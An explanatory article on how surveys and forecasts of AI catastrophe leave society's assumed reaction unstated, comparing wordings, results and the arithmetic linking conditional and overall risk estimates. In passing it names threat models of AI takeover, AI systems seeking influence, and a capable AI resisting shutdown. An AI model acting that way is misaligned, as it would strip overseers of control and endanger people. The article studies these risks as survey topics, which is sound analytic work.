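# How to word AI catastrophe questions so that the assumed reaction of society is explicit

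## Why does an AI catastrophe estimate depend on how society is assumed to react?

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's judgment of the probability that artificial intelligence will do severe and widespread harm to humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so the probability cannot be calculated from past cases. The estimate depends partly on what the person expects others to do, such as whether developers will slow down or governments will regulate them. Many questions and answers about AI catastrophe leave these expectations unstated.

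One widely quoted estimate dates from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied on X that Coxon was right. Axios quoted his estimate in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

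The quoted words specify a harm, the death of all humans, and a period of ten years. They contain no response assumption, which here means what a person supposes about society's reaction when giving a probability, whether by choice or because the question specifies it. Hubinger may have meant a forecast that already accounts for the chance of new laws and safety breakthroughs, or the risk if Anthropic and its rivals carry on as they are. The remark about the missing plan fits both readings. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised the estimate as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the words Axios quoted. Maxwell's wording suggests that safeguards could lower the figure, although the original wording leaves open the possibility that the figure already accounts for them.

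Society has some time to react, because the estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

### Who gives the estimates, and what they are estimates of

Elicitation is the structured collection of probability judgments from people. A survey asks many people the same questions once. A panel is smaller, and its members can usually revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. In a tournament, the organisers score forecasts against what happens and reward accuracy. This works poorly for extinction because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

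The respondents may be AI researchers, staff of AI safety organisations, specialists in other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, or members of the public. Some studies also recruit superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. A machine learning researcher may have a good sense of how hard alignment is but little sense of how legislatures behave, while the reverse may be true of an experienced political forecaster. An estimate of AI catastrophe draws on both kinds of knowledge, and readers cannot tell from a single percentage how much each contributed.

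Studies use several terms for the harm. "Catastrophe" is the loosest, so a study that uses it needs a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's people within five years. "Extinction" means that no humans remain. "Existential catastrophe" means the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs.

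A related term is "AI takeover", which Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would have no more success than one individual trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if they did not. A permanent takeover that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, and it would not meet any threshold based on deaths.

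### Who can respond, and when

A societal response is anything that governments, AI developers or the public do to reduce the risk, from safety testing to a halt in development. Responses differ in who acts and in whether they come before or after a warning event. A warning event is an incident or disclosure that makes the danger clear to many people but is not itself the catastrophe. The table gives examples.

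| Who acts | Before a warning event | After a warning event |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Tests models for dangerous abilities; protects them from theft | Withdraws a model; pauses training |
| A government | Requires safety tests or a licence for the largest models | Orders a shutdown; restricts access to computing power |
| A group of states | Agrees on common limits and inspections | Negotiates a halt that each side can verify |
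| The public | Campaigns for regulation; weighs the issue when voting | Protests; boycotts the companies involved |

The timing matters to forecasters because late responses need a warning to set them off. Forecasters can count on the responses in the right-hand column if they expect small, visible AI failures before a disastrous one. If they expect the first serious failure to be catastrophic, they have to rely on people acting on argument and foresight alone.

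Coxon's resignation was a small warning event of this sort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew further when the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Attention and calls for a slowdown do not reduce the risk until somebody slows down, so they hardly count as a response yet, but they do change the odds of one. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have changed their estimate between the start and the middle of September without learning anything new about the technology.

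The effect of one response can also depend on another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported Christiano's view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, and that reaching that level would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. The argument is that if a company slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. If so, a pause reduces the risk less when the company's security is weak than when it is strong, and two forecasters who are told only to assume "a pause" can't be sure they have the same response in mind.

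### With and without new intervention

Discussions of AI risk often use two figures. The no-new-intervention figure is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adds to the precautions in place at a stated date. It assumes that the tests companies already run and the laws already in force continue. Studies often call this scenario "business as usual", though its exact content varies between studies. The all-things-considered figure is a forecast that accounts for every possible response, weighted by how likely each one is.

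Christiano gave something close to both an all-things-considered estimate and a no-new-intervention estimate in a single answer. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him for the risk of an AI takeover. Christiano put it nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and said it would be "significantly more" if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down much. The 10% seems to be an all-things-considered estimate. For the higher estimate, Christiano stated the response he was assuming, but it is not quite a no-new-intervention estimate, because developers who went full speed ahead might drop precautions they take now. Constantin reported both parts of the answer, but the headline included only the 10%.

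The Toronto lectures a week earlier had the same structure. Wells reported that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow development sharply and so lower the risk, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then. He gave no number for that case, so a listener who wanted an unconditional forecast had to guess how far below one half it was.

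Some risk claims are explicitly conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI. It describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, but holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Anyone who repeats the first half as a prediction that humanity will die out has dropped the condition. The claim also differs from an estimate that assumes no new intervention, because it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. Even if nobody intervened, that might not happen within a fixed period, because the technology could take longer than expected.

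### The arithmetic that links the figures

The law of total probability connects the risk under each response to the plain forecast. In words: sort all the possible futures into groups according to the response that occurs, take the risk of catastrophe within each group, multiply it by the probability of that group, and add up the results. The overall risk is thus a weighted average of the risks in the separate groups. Write C for the catastrophe, however the question defines it, and R for a response. Then

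P(C) = sum of P(C given R) × P(R),

where the sum runs over every possible response, including none. The groups must not overlap and must together cover every future. With only two possibilities, a strong response or no new response, the formula becomes

P(C) = P(C given strong response) × P(strong response) + P(C given no new response) × P(no new response).

Suppose that the risk is 30% with no new response and 6% with a strong one, and that a strong response has a 60% chance of happening. The all-things-considered figure is then

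0.06 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.036 + 0.120 = 0.156, or 15.6%.

It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures. A strong response comes in 600 of them, and 36 of those end in catastrophe. No new response comes in the other 400, and 120 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 156 in all. (The example takes the risk in futures where nobody responds to be the same as the risk if one removed the response and changed nothing else, which need not hold when the danger itself provokes the response.)

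Suppose two people share all of these beliefs and are asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. One takes the question to be about where the present course leads and answers 30%. The other takes it as a request for a forecast and answers 16%. A survey would record the first person as nearly twice as worried as the second, even though they agree completely.

If a strong response has a 60% chance and cuts the risk by four-fifths, as in the example, the all-things-considered forecast is always 52% of the risk without new intervention. If the low end of Hubinger's estimate, 10%, was an all-things-considered forecast, the risk without new intervention would be about 19%. If the 10% described the risk without new intervention, the all-things-considered forecast would be about 5%. The 60% and the four-fifths are invented for illustration, and Hubinger may hold quite different views on both,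 but a gap between 5% and 19% is wide enough to matter to anyone who uses the estimate.

Matching estimates can be just as misleading as different ones. Someone who thinks the technology is extremely dangerous but society is fairly competent might put the risk at 60% with no new response and 5% with a strong one. If they give the strong response an 80% chance, their overall estimate is 16%. Someone who thinks the technology is less dangerous but has little faith in politicians might put the risk at 17% with no new response and 3% with a strong one, and give the strong response only a 10% chance. Their overall estimate also rounds to 16%. The two disagree about how dangerous the technology is, how likely a strong response is and how much it would reduce the risk, all of which matter for policy. If they were asked only for their overall estimates, they would appear to agree.

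The most useful figure depends on who is using it. A minister deciding whether to act needs both the 30% and the 6%, because the difference between them is how much a strong response would reduce the risk. An insurer or a pension fund, which cannot influence the outcome, needs the 16%. Neither can work out the figure they need from an estimate if they don't know what response it assumes.

Estimates are also hard to compare when it is unclear what harm they cover and over what period. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted another figure from Christiano's Toronto lectures, "maybe 20 percent" within a year, for a harm broader than takeover because it includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. Wilkins also applied the coin flip to the next year or so, whereas Wells gave three years. A question can settle both points by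 defining the harm and giving an end date, but it would still leave society's assumed reaction open. Hubinger's sentence, for example, specifies the death of all humans within a decade but could still mean either figure.

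## What have the main surveys asked, and what did they leave unsaid?

Survey designers can tell respondents what to assume about society's reaction to AI. Some questions state what governments or developers will do, while others rule out certain responses and leave the rest open. Most of the well-known questions about AI catastrophe don't mention society's reaction. The surveys do contain one phrase that sounds like an assumption about it, an instruction to suppose that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", but this applies to questions about when advanced AI will arrive, not the harm it might do.

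### The early surveys

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking them, among other things, about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie's brief published account mentions no condition about what people would do to prevent a takeover.

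In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

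The instruction about disruption appeared in the question that asked by what year such a machine would exist, and it began "for the purposes of this question", which limited it to timing. For the question about impact, Müller and Bostrom instead told respondents to assume that the machine would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave the worst outcome 18%. The average was 24% among participants in the general intelligence conferences and 18% among those from the philosophy conference, but 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

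The impact question assumes that the machine will exist "at some point", which rules out only one response from society, a permanent and successful ban. Every other response remains possible, including a fifty-year ban, because the question sets no date. Respondents had to decide for themselves how carefully the world would handle the machine once it arrived.

### The clause about disruption

The same clause appears in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series run by the research group AI Impacts. The 2023 survey, the largest with published results, received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those the organisers contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its questions and results.

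Grace and colleagues asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The other question asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Only the first question included the clause. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although the two events seem almost the same. Grace and colleagues name the clause as one possible reason for the gap. Another is that respondents to the automation question first had to consider several specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. The survey did not vary the clause on its own,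 so nobody knows how much of the 69-year gap it explains.

It is unclear whether the clause counts a regulatory pause as a major negative disruption. If governments banned the largest training runs for five years, a researcher whose work depended on them could reasonably call that both major and negative. But the clause refers to "human scientific activity" in general, most of which would carry on, and a researcher who thought the pause wise would not call it negative. In an earlier survey, from 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", which suggests a war or a pandemic more than a law. Müller and Bostrom tried to keep their questions comparable with earlier ones, so they may have meant something similar, but their respondents saw only the later wording. Respondents who took the clause to rule out a pause would tend to give earlier dates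 than those who allowed for one, even if they agreed about the technology.

Other instructions in the timing questions exclude some of society's choices more clearly. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a law against robot surgeons would not delay the date when surgery counts as automatable. For 39 narrower tasks, they told respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system.

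The extinction questions, as published, include none of these instructions. The clause about disruption would make little sense there anyway. Human extinction would end scientific activity, so a respondent who took the clause literally would have to answer close to zero.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

In 2023, each respondent who reached the extinction question saw one of three randomly assigned versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The means below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

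| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control, but also in other ways, such as deliberate misuse. The narrower event therefore cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet the people asked about the narrower event gave higher answers. No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. But people were assigned to versions at random, so the groups should differ only by chance, and chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference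 (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) is about 1.2 points. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per version, also produced medians of 5% and 10%.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the effect look bigger than it was. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for the general version and 51% for the loss-of-control version.

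This comparison shows that wording can move answers in the opposite direction from the one logic requires. It doesn't show how an assumption about society's response would affect them, because none of the three versions stated one. The word "inability" might have acted as a hint, since it suggests that people tried to keep control and failed. Or the narrower version may have given respondents a more definite story to picture. Isolating the effect of the assumption would require two versions that differed only in a clause about society's response, and the published waves contain no such pair.

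A question's format can also affect answers more than its content does. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents a version of Müller and Bostrom's impact question, which again assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. That assumption should raise the estimated risk, because it excludes futures in which the technology never arrives. Yet the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst. Some may also not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad. Comparing the two questions would therefore mismeasure the assumption's effect.

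AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that all four questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, and concludes that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk however the question is worded. This is good evidence that the result did not come from a single odd phrase. But all four questions leave most or all of society's response unspecified, so their agreement cannot show whether the 5% is a no-new-intervention figure, an all-things-considered figure or a mixture of the two.

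The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2% for the same outcome in a separate 2019 survey. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024. Its FAQ, written after the 2023 results had appeared in a journal, listed the new results as "coming soon".

### Forecasters and safety specialists

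The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI and other large risks. Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. According to Grace and colleagues, the question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts ran from 0.49% to 10%.

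The question specifies a cause, a harm and a date, but not what response from society to assume. Asking for a forecast suggests that the estimate should account for everything likely to affect the outcome, including that response, particularly to superforecasters, who are used to predicting what governments will do. If they allowed for a strong response and the AI experts did not, some of the gap between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% would reflect different readings of the question. The medians alone cannot show whether that happened. When the organisers asked participants in a follow-up question to assume that advanced AI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, but this question also left society's response unspecified.

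The tournament's organisers also found a much larger wording effect among college graduates. Some saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than other graduates'. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and training in numbers may protect AI researchers from so large a shift, though they did not test this in their own survey.

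A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders specified even less. The respondents attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. The question doesn't specify a cause, so a respondent could include a nuclear war unrelated to AI. It also doesn't specify how society responds, which is especially awkward for these respondents because many of them work on AI policy or safety research. Their own efforts are part of the societal response, and they had to decide whether to count on those efforts.

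The attendees also come from a community that already takes the risk seriously, and for that reason alone would be expected to give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. Their 25% is therefore no evidence that leaving out the assumption about society's response raised the estimates.

### A survey about the off switch

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey did not ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, popularly called "P(doom)". One of the statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", is directly about a societal response.

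About 35% of the experts agreed with it. The average score was 2.93 among academics, 2.71 in industry and 1.29 among AI safety researchers, although the last group had at most about ten members. People who agreed also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field treats both beliefs as part of a view of AI as a controllable tool rather than an uncontrollable agent.

The correlation suggests that beliefs about what people can do in an emergency are related to beliefs about the danger. It doesn't establish which belief leads to the other, or how either would affect a probability estimate. The statement also combines several judgments. Someone might disagree with it because they think a capable AI could resist shutdown, that nobody would notice the bad behaviour in time, or that a company would be reluctant to switch off a profitable product. The first reason concerns the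 technology and the other two concern society. A question about the probability of catastrophe would have to treat them differently, since a better-run society could fix the second and third problems but perhaps not the first.

### A question that fixes the response

In March 2026, the organisers of a book event at Harvard University took the general question from the 2023 survey and added an assumption about society's response: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him.

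Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate means of 50.5% before and 56.9% after.

Even the first mean is about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the added sentence, because no group saw the question without it. Kestin and Soares say the sentence may have pushed estimates up, but they list several other explanations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and few of its members were AI researchers. Respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also progressed rapidly for more than two years since the 2023 survey. The rise during the event doesn't reveal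 the sentence's effect either, because the sentence was there both times.

The sentence brings the Harvard figures closer to the risk without new intervention, but it doesn't cover every way society might respond. "External intervention" presumably includes new laws and court orders. It doesn't cover precautions that companies take voluntarily, so one respondent could imagine a developer pausing while another imagined a race. "Largely unimpeded" might also mean fewer restrictions than companies faced in March 2026, in which case the answer would apply to a riskier course than the present one.

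Reports of survey results can easily omit the condition. The abstract of Kestin and Soares's paper first describes the risk as "resulting from unimpeded AI development". Its next sentence gives the median after the event as 70%, the midpoint of the range, but describes it only as the probability of existential risk from advanced AI.

### The wordings compared

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Response assumption | Result for the worst outcome |
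|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Long-run impact, if human-level AI exists | Hints: no permanent ban | Mean 18% |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023, impact question | Long-run impact, if human-level AI exists | Hints: no permanent ban | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023, extinction questions | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Omits | Medians 5%, 10% and 5% |
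| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Omits | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) |
| Field, 2025 | Agreement with nine statements | Hints: one asks about switching AI off | No probability |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, any cause | Omits | Median 25% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Fixes: companies largely unimpeded | Median range 40–60% before the event, 60–80% after |

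The results in the last column cannot be averaged into a single estimate because the surveys differ in who answered, which harm and period they covered, and how people gave their answers. The results also cannot be adjusted to a common assumption about society's reaction, because nobody has measured how much stating one would change the answers within any of these groups.

Some surveys have asked researchers directly about one possible response, a slowdown. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they did not have to wonder whether a cautious company would fall behind its rivals. The extinction questions lack this kind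 of detail. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

These answers show what researchers want to happen, but an all-things-considered estimate depends on what they expect to happen. The published results of the 2023 survey do not show how likely respondents thought a slowdown was.

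## Do respondents fill the gap in different ways?

Some respondents do fill the gap in different ways. In comments on a 2021 survey of people who work on AI risk, respondents explained which world they had pictured, and the worlds differed. One wrote that their answer would have doubled under another reading of the question. These comments show that people can read the same wording with different assumptions about how society responds, but not how common this is or how far it shifts the result of a large survey.

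### Different readings and real disagreement

Two people may give different answers because they understood the question differently or because they disagree about the world. In the earlier invented example, the answers of 30% and 16% differed only because the two people read the question differently. Both thought that a strong response had a 60% chance of happening and would cut the risk by four-fifths, but only the second person included it in their answer.

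Now suppose that both count new responses, but the first person is sure that none will come. Their answers are again 30% and 16%, but this time because they disagree about politics. They would also give these answers if they disagreed only about the technology, with the first person putting the risk without new precautions at 58%.

A researcher can separate the three cases by asking both people two further questions, each with a stated assumption.

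| Follow-up question | They read the first question differently | They disagree about society | They disagree about the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody adds to present precautions | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 58% and 30% |
| Forecast that counts every possible response | 16% and 16% | 30% and 16% | 30% and 16% |

If two people still give different answers in at least one row when both work from the same assumption, they really disagree and did not just read the question differently. Both follow-ups are needed because the first cannot separate a difference in reading from a disagreement about society, and the second cannot separate the two kinds of disagreement.

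Real respondents will often mix the two readings. Someone who expects nothing from governments has little reason to think about them, and may answer as if the question excluded government action. That person would give nearly the same number under either reading. The reading matters most for people who think a response is both likely and effective.

### A survey that described a huge safety effort

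In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff of the institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people replied. The first question was how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The second question was the same, except that the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ranged from roughly 1% to 99%.

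"Not enough" research implies a comparison with some larger amount, so the organiser added a note describing a world to compare with ours. That world was to be as similar to ours as possible except for "a huge civilizational effort" on technical safety. Respondents might imagine, for example, a technology for running human minds on computers. It would let ten thousand top researchers work together on safety for 200 subjective years, well before human-level AI arrived, without changing anything else. The note described the imaginary world's response in some detail, but respondents still had to judge for themselves how much safety work and regulation the real world would produce.

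Respondents pictured different things even with the note in front of them. One, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation able to carry out such a project must be willing to pause everything else while it did so, and thought that this willingness alone would remove the vast majority of the risk. Another, who answered 20% to both questions, remarked that a world with so much technical work would surely put far more effort into governance and ethics as well. This respondent called the extra effort a possible confounder (a second cause mixed up with the one in the question) and was unsure how to handle it. A third imagined only alignment research going "much better", not an ideal effort.

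The most useful comment came from someone who answered 15% and 30%. This respondent saw two ways to understand the 200 years of research. The researchers might finish their work and hand a blueprint to whoever was building the AI, who might or might not follow it. Or they might build the AI themselves, slowly and carefully. The respondent assumed the first, and wrote that under the second their answer to the first question would rise to about the same as their answer to the second, 30%. (A more effective response raises the figure here because the question is about how much humanity loses by not making the effort.)

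The second question didn't describe a comparison world. One respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, asked whether to compare a future in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want with the default future or with one in which humanity makes a serious effort to solve alignment. The respondent chose the default future and gave no figure for the other comparison.

Three more people did give a second figure, though their doubts were about which failures to count and not about society's response.

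| Question | Reading the respondent used | Answer | Other reading | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers hand over a blueprint | 15% | Researchers build the AI themselves | About 30% |
| Second | Includes futures in which advanced AI never arrives | 50% | A narrower reading | About 15% |
| Second | AI systems act in ways that are bad for the future overall | 56% | AI systems depart from what their deployers wanted, taken literally | About 38% |
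| Second | Disasters caused by careless deployers count as unintended | 96% | They do not count | About 85% |

Each row compares answers from the same person, so disagreement between people cannot explain the change. These comments are therefore the most direct evidence available that how someone reads a question can, by itself, double their answer or cut it by two-thirds. But they come from only four people, and only one of them was unsure about society's response.

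The organiser published comments from 19 of the 44 respondents, and noticed that people with high estimates tended to comment more. Those who found the questions clear had little reason to comment, and some who didn't comment may have misread the questions without knowing it. So the comments can't show what percentage of respondents pictured a different response from society. The survey's format may also have caused some of the confusion, because it asked people to compare the real future with an elaborate imaginary one, which a plain question about extinction doesn't require.

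### Questions that start from the catastrophe

A question can avoid part of the problem by telling respondents that the catastrophe has already happened. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) did this in August 2020 with 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios were a single hostile AI system taking over the world, many AI systems learning by accident to seek influence, AI systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. There was also an option for anything else.

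The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. Respondents were also not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

If a question assumes that a catastrophe has happened, respondents don't have to estimate how likely society is to prevent one, but they still have to decide how prevention failed. Governments may never have tried, may have acted too late, or may have passed laws that a developer evaded. Each of these histories makes some scenarios more likely than others.

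Suppose, for illustration, that misuse and an AI takeover would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody responded. A respondent who ignores society's response will give each a 50% chance of being the cause once a catastrophe has happened. A second respondent expects society to prevent four-fifths of the misuse catastrophes but only one-fifth of the takeovers. That leaves a 2% chance of a catastrophe from misuse and 8% from takeover, so this respondent will give misuse 20% and takeover 80%. The two would agree only if the second expected society to prevent the same share of both. Such differences could explain some of the variation that Clarke and colleagues found, but differing views of the technology would also produce variation, and the published results cannot separate the two explanations.

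A further difficulty was that the definition of the catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the results objected that this mixed the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little, since a civilisation that refused to use AI might also fall permanently short of its potential. One of the organisers agreed that the definition covered both, defended combining them because humanity could have avoided either outcome by deciding differently, and conceded that the instructions should have made this clear. The mixture is awkward in a question about society's response. A permanent ban on advanced AI would prevent the first kind of failure and cause the second, so two respondents could both assume a strict ban and move their estimates in opposite directions.

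### What forecasters wrote about society's reaction

The fullest record of people's reasons comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after superforecasters and AI experts had disagreed widely in its earlier tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it read, forecast and debated with one another online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The question included no assumption about how society would respond.

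The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond.

The sceptics were fairly explicit on the last point. A participant with the alias Kim wrote that "humans will react to growing potential threat", and Hank expected people to try to shut AI down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways. James thought that AI experts underestimated both how many safeguards there would be and how much an imperfect safeguard could help. Blake thought humanity had a much stronger collective sense of self-preservation than the other group seemed to assume.

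Several concerned participants had also considered how society would respond, but unlike the sceptics they expected it to respond poorly. Teshi called the leading AI laboratories reckless and doubted that they would ever be careful enough. Riley pointed to economic and political incentives to press ahead whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and Yael thought that coordination across civilisation looked hard. Their disagreement with the sceptics on this point therefore looks real.

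The clearest sign that respondents assume different reactions comes from within the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave policy or public attention as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the reaction had exceeded expectations that were already "fairly high". Both seem to have assumed some response from the start and then changed their minds about its strength. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model".

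So two people in the same group, answering the same question, began with 25% and 21%, and only the 25% seems to have allowed for much of a response. Anyone comparing the two figures would have thought the person who gave 21% was slightly less worried. However, the news may have played a part as well as the omission, because the third participant also wrote that regulation "now" seemed somewhat likely. And someone can forget about regulation while fully understanding that the question calls for a complete forecast. Whether we call it a different reading or an oversight, the 21% rested on a different assumption about society's response from the 18%.

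Some sceptics adjusted their forecasts for similar reasons. One lowered theirs partly because tighter regulation seemed likely to make the technology stagnate. Another raised theirs a little because people might come to depend on AI too much to regulate it. Both were evidently forecasting how society would behave as well as how the technology would develop.

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their most important disagreement with the other side. Some sceptics mentioned how society would respond, but no concerned participant named policy responses. The concerned participants may still have considered policy in their forecasts but thought that other disagreements mattered more.

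### How much of the gap comes from expectations about society?

Rosenberg and colleagues do not estimate how much of the gap comes from expectations about society's response, or from any of the other three reasons. But they did ask both groups to estimate the risk assuming a particular response had happened by 2030, and they used the other answers to calculate the risk if it had not. This is a rough version of the test described above. If the gap came mainly from the groups picturing different responses, it should shrink a great deal when everyone assumes the same one.

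| Assumption about events by 2030 | Median risk by 2100, concerned | Median risk by 2100, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None stated (forecast at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The US government adopts at least 5 of 12 listed AI policies | 18% | 0.10% |
| It does not | 28% | 0.14% |
| States enforce an international pause in AI research of at least six months | 9% | 0.09% |
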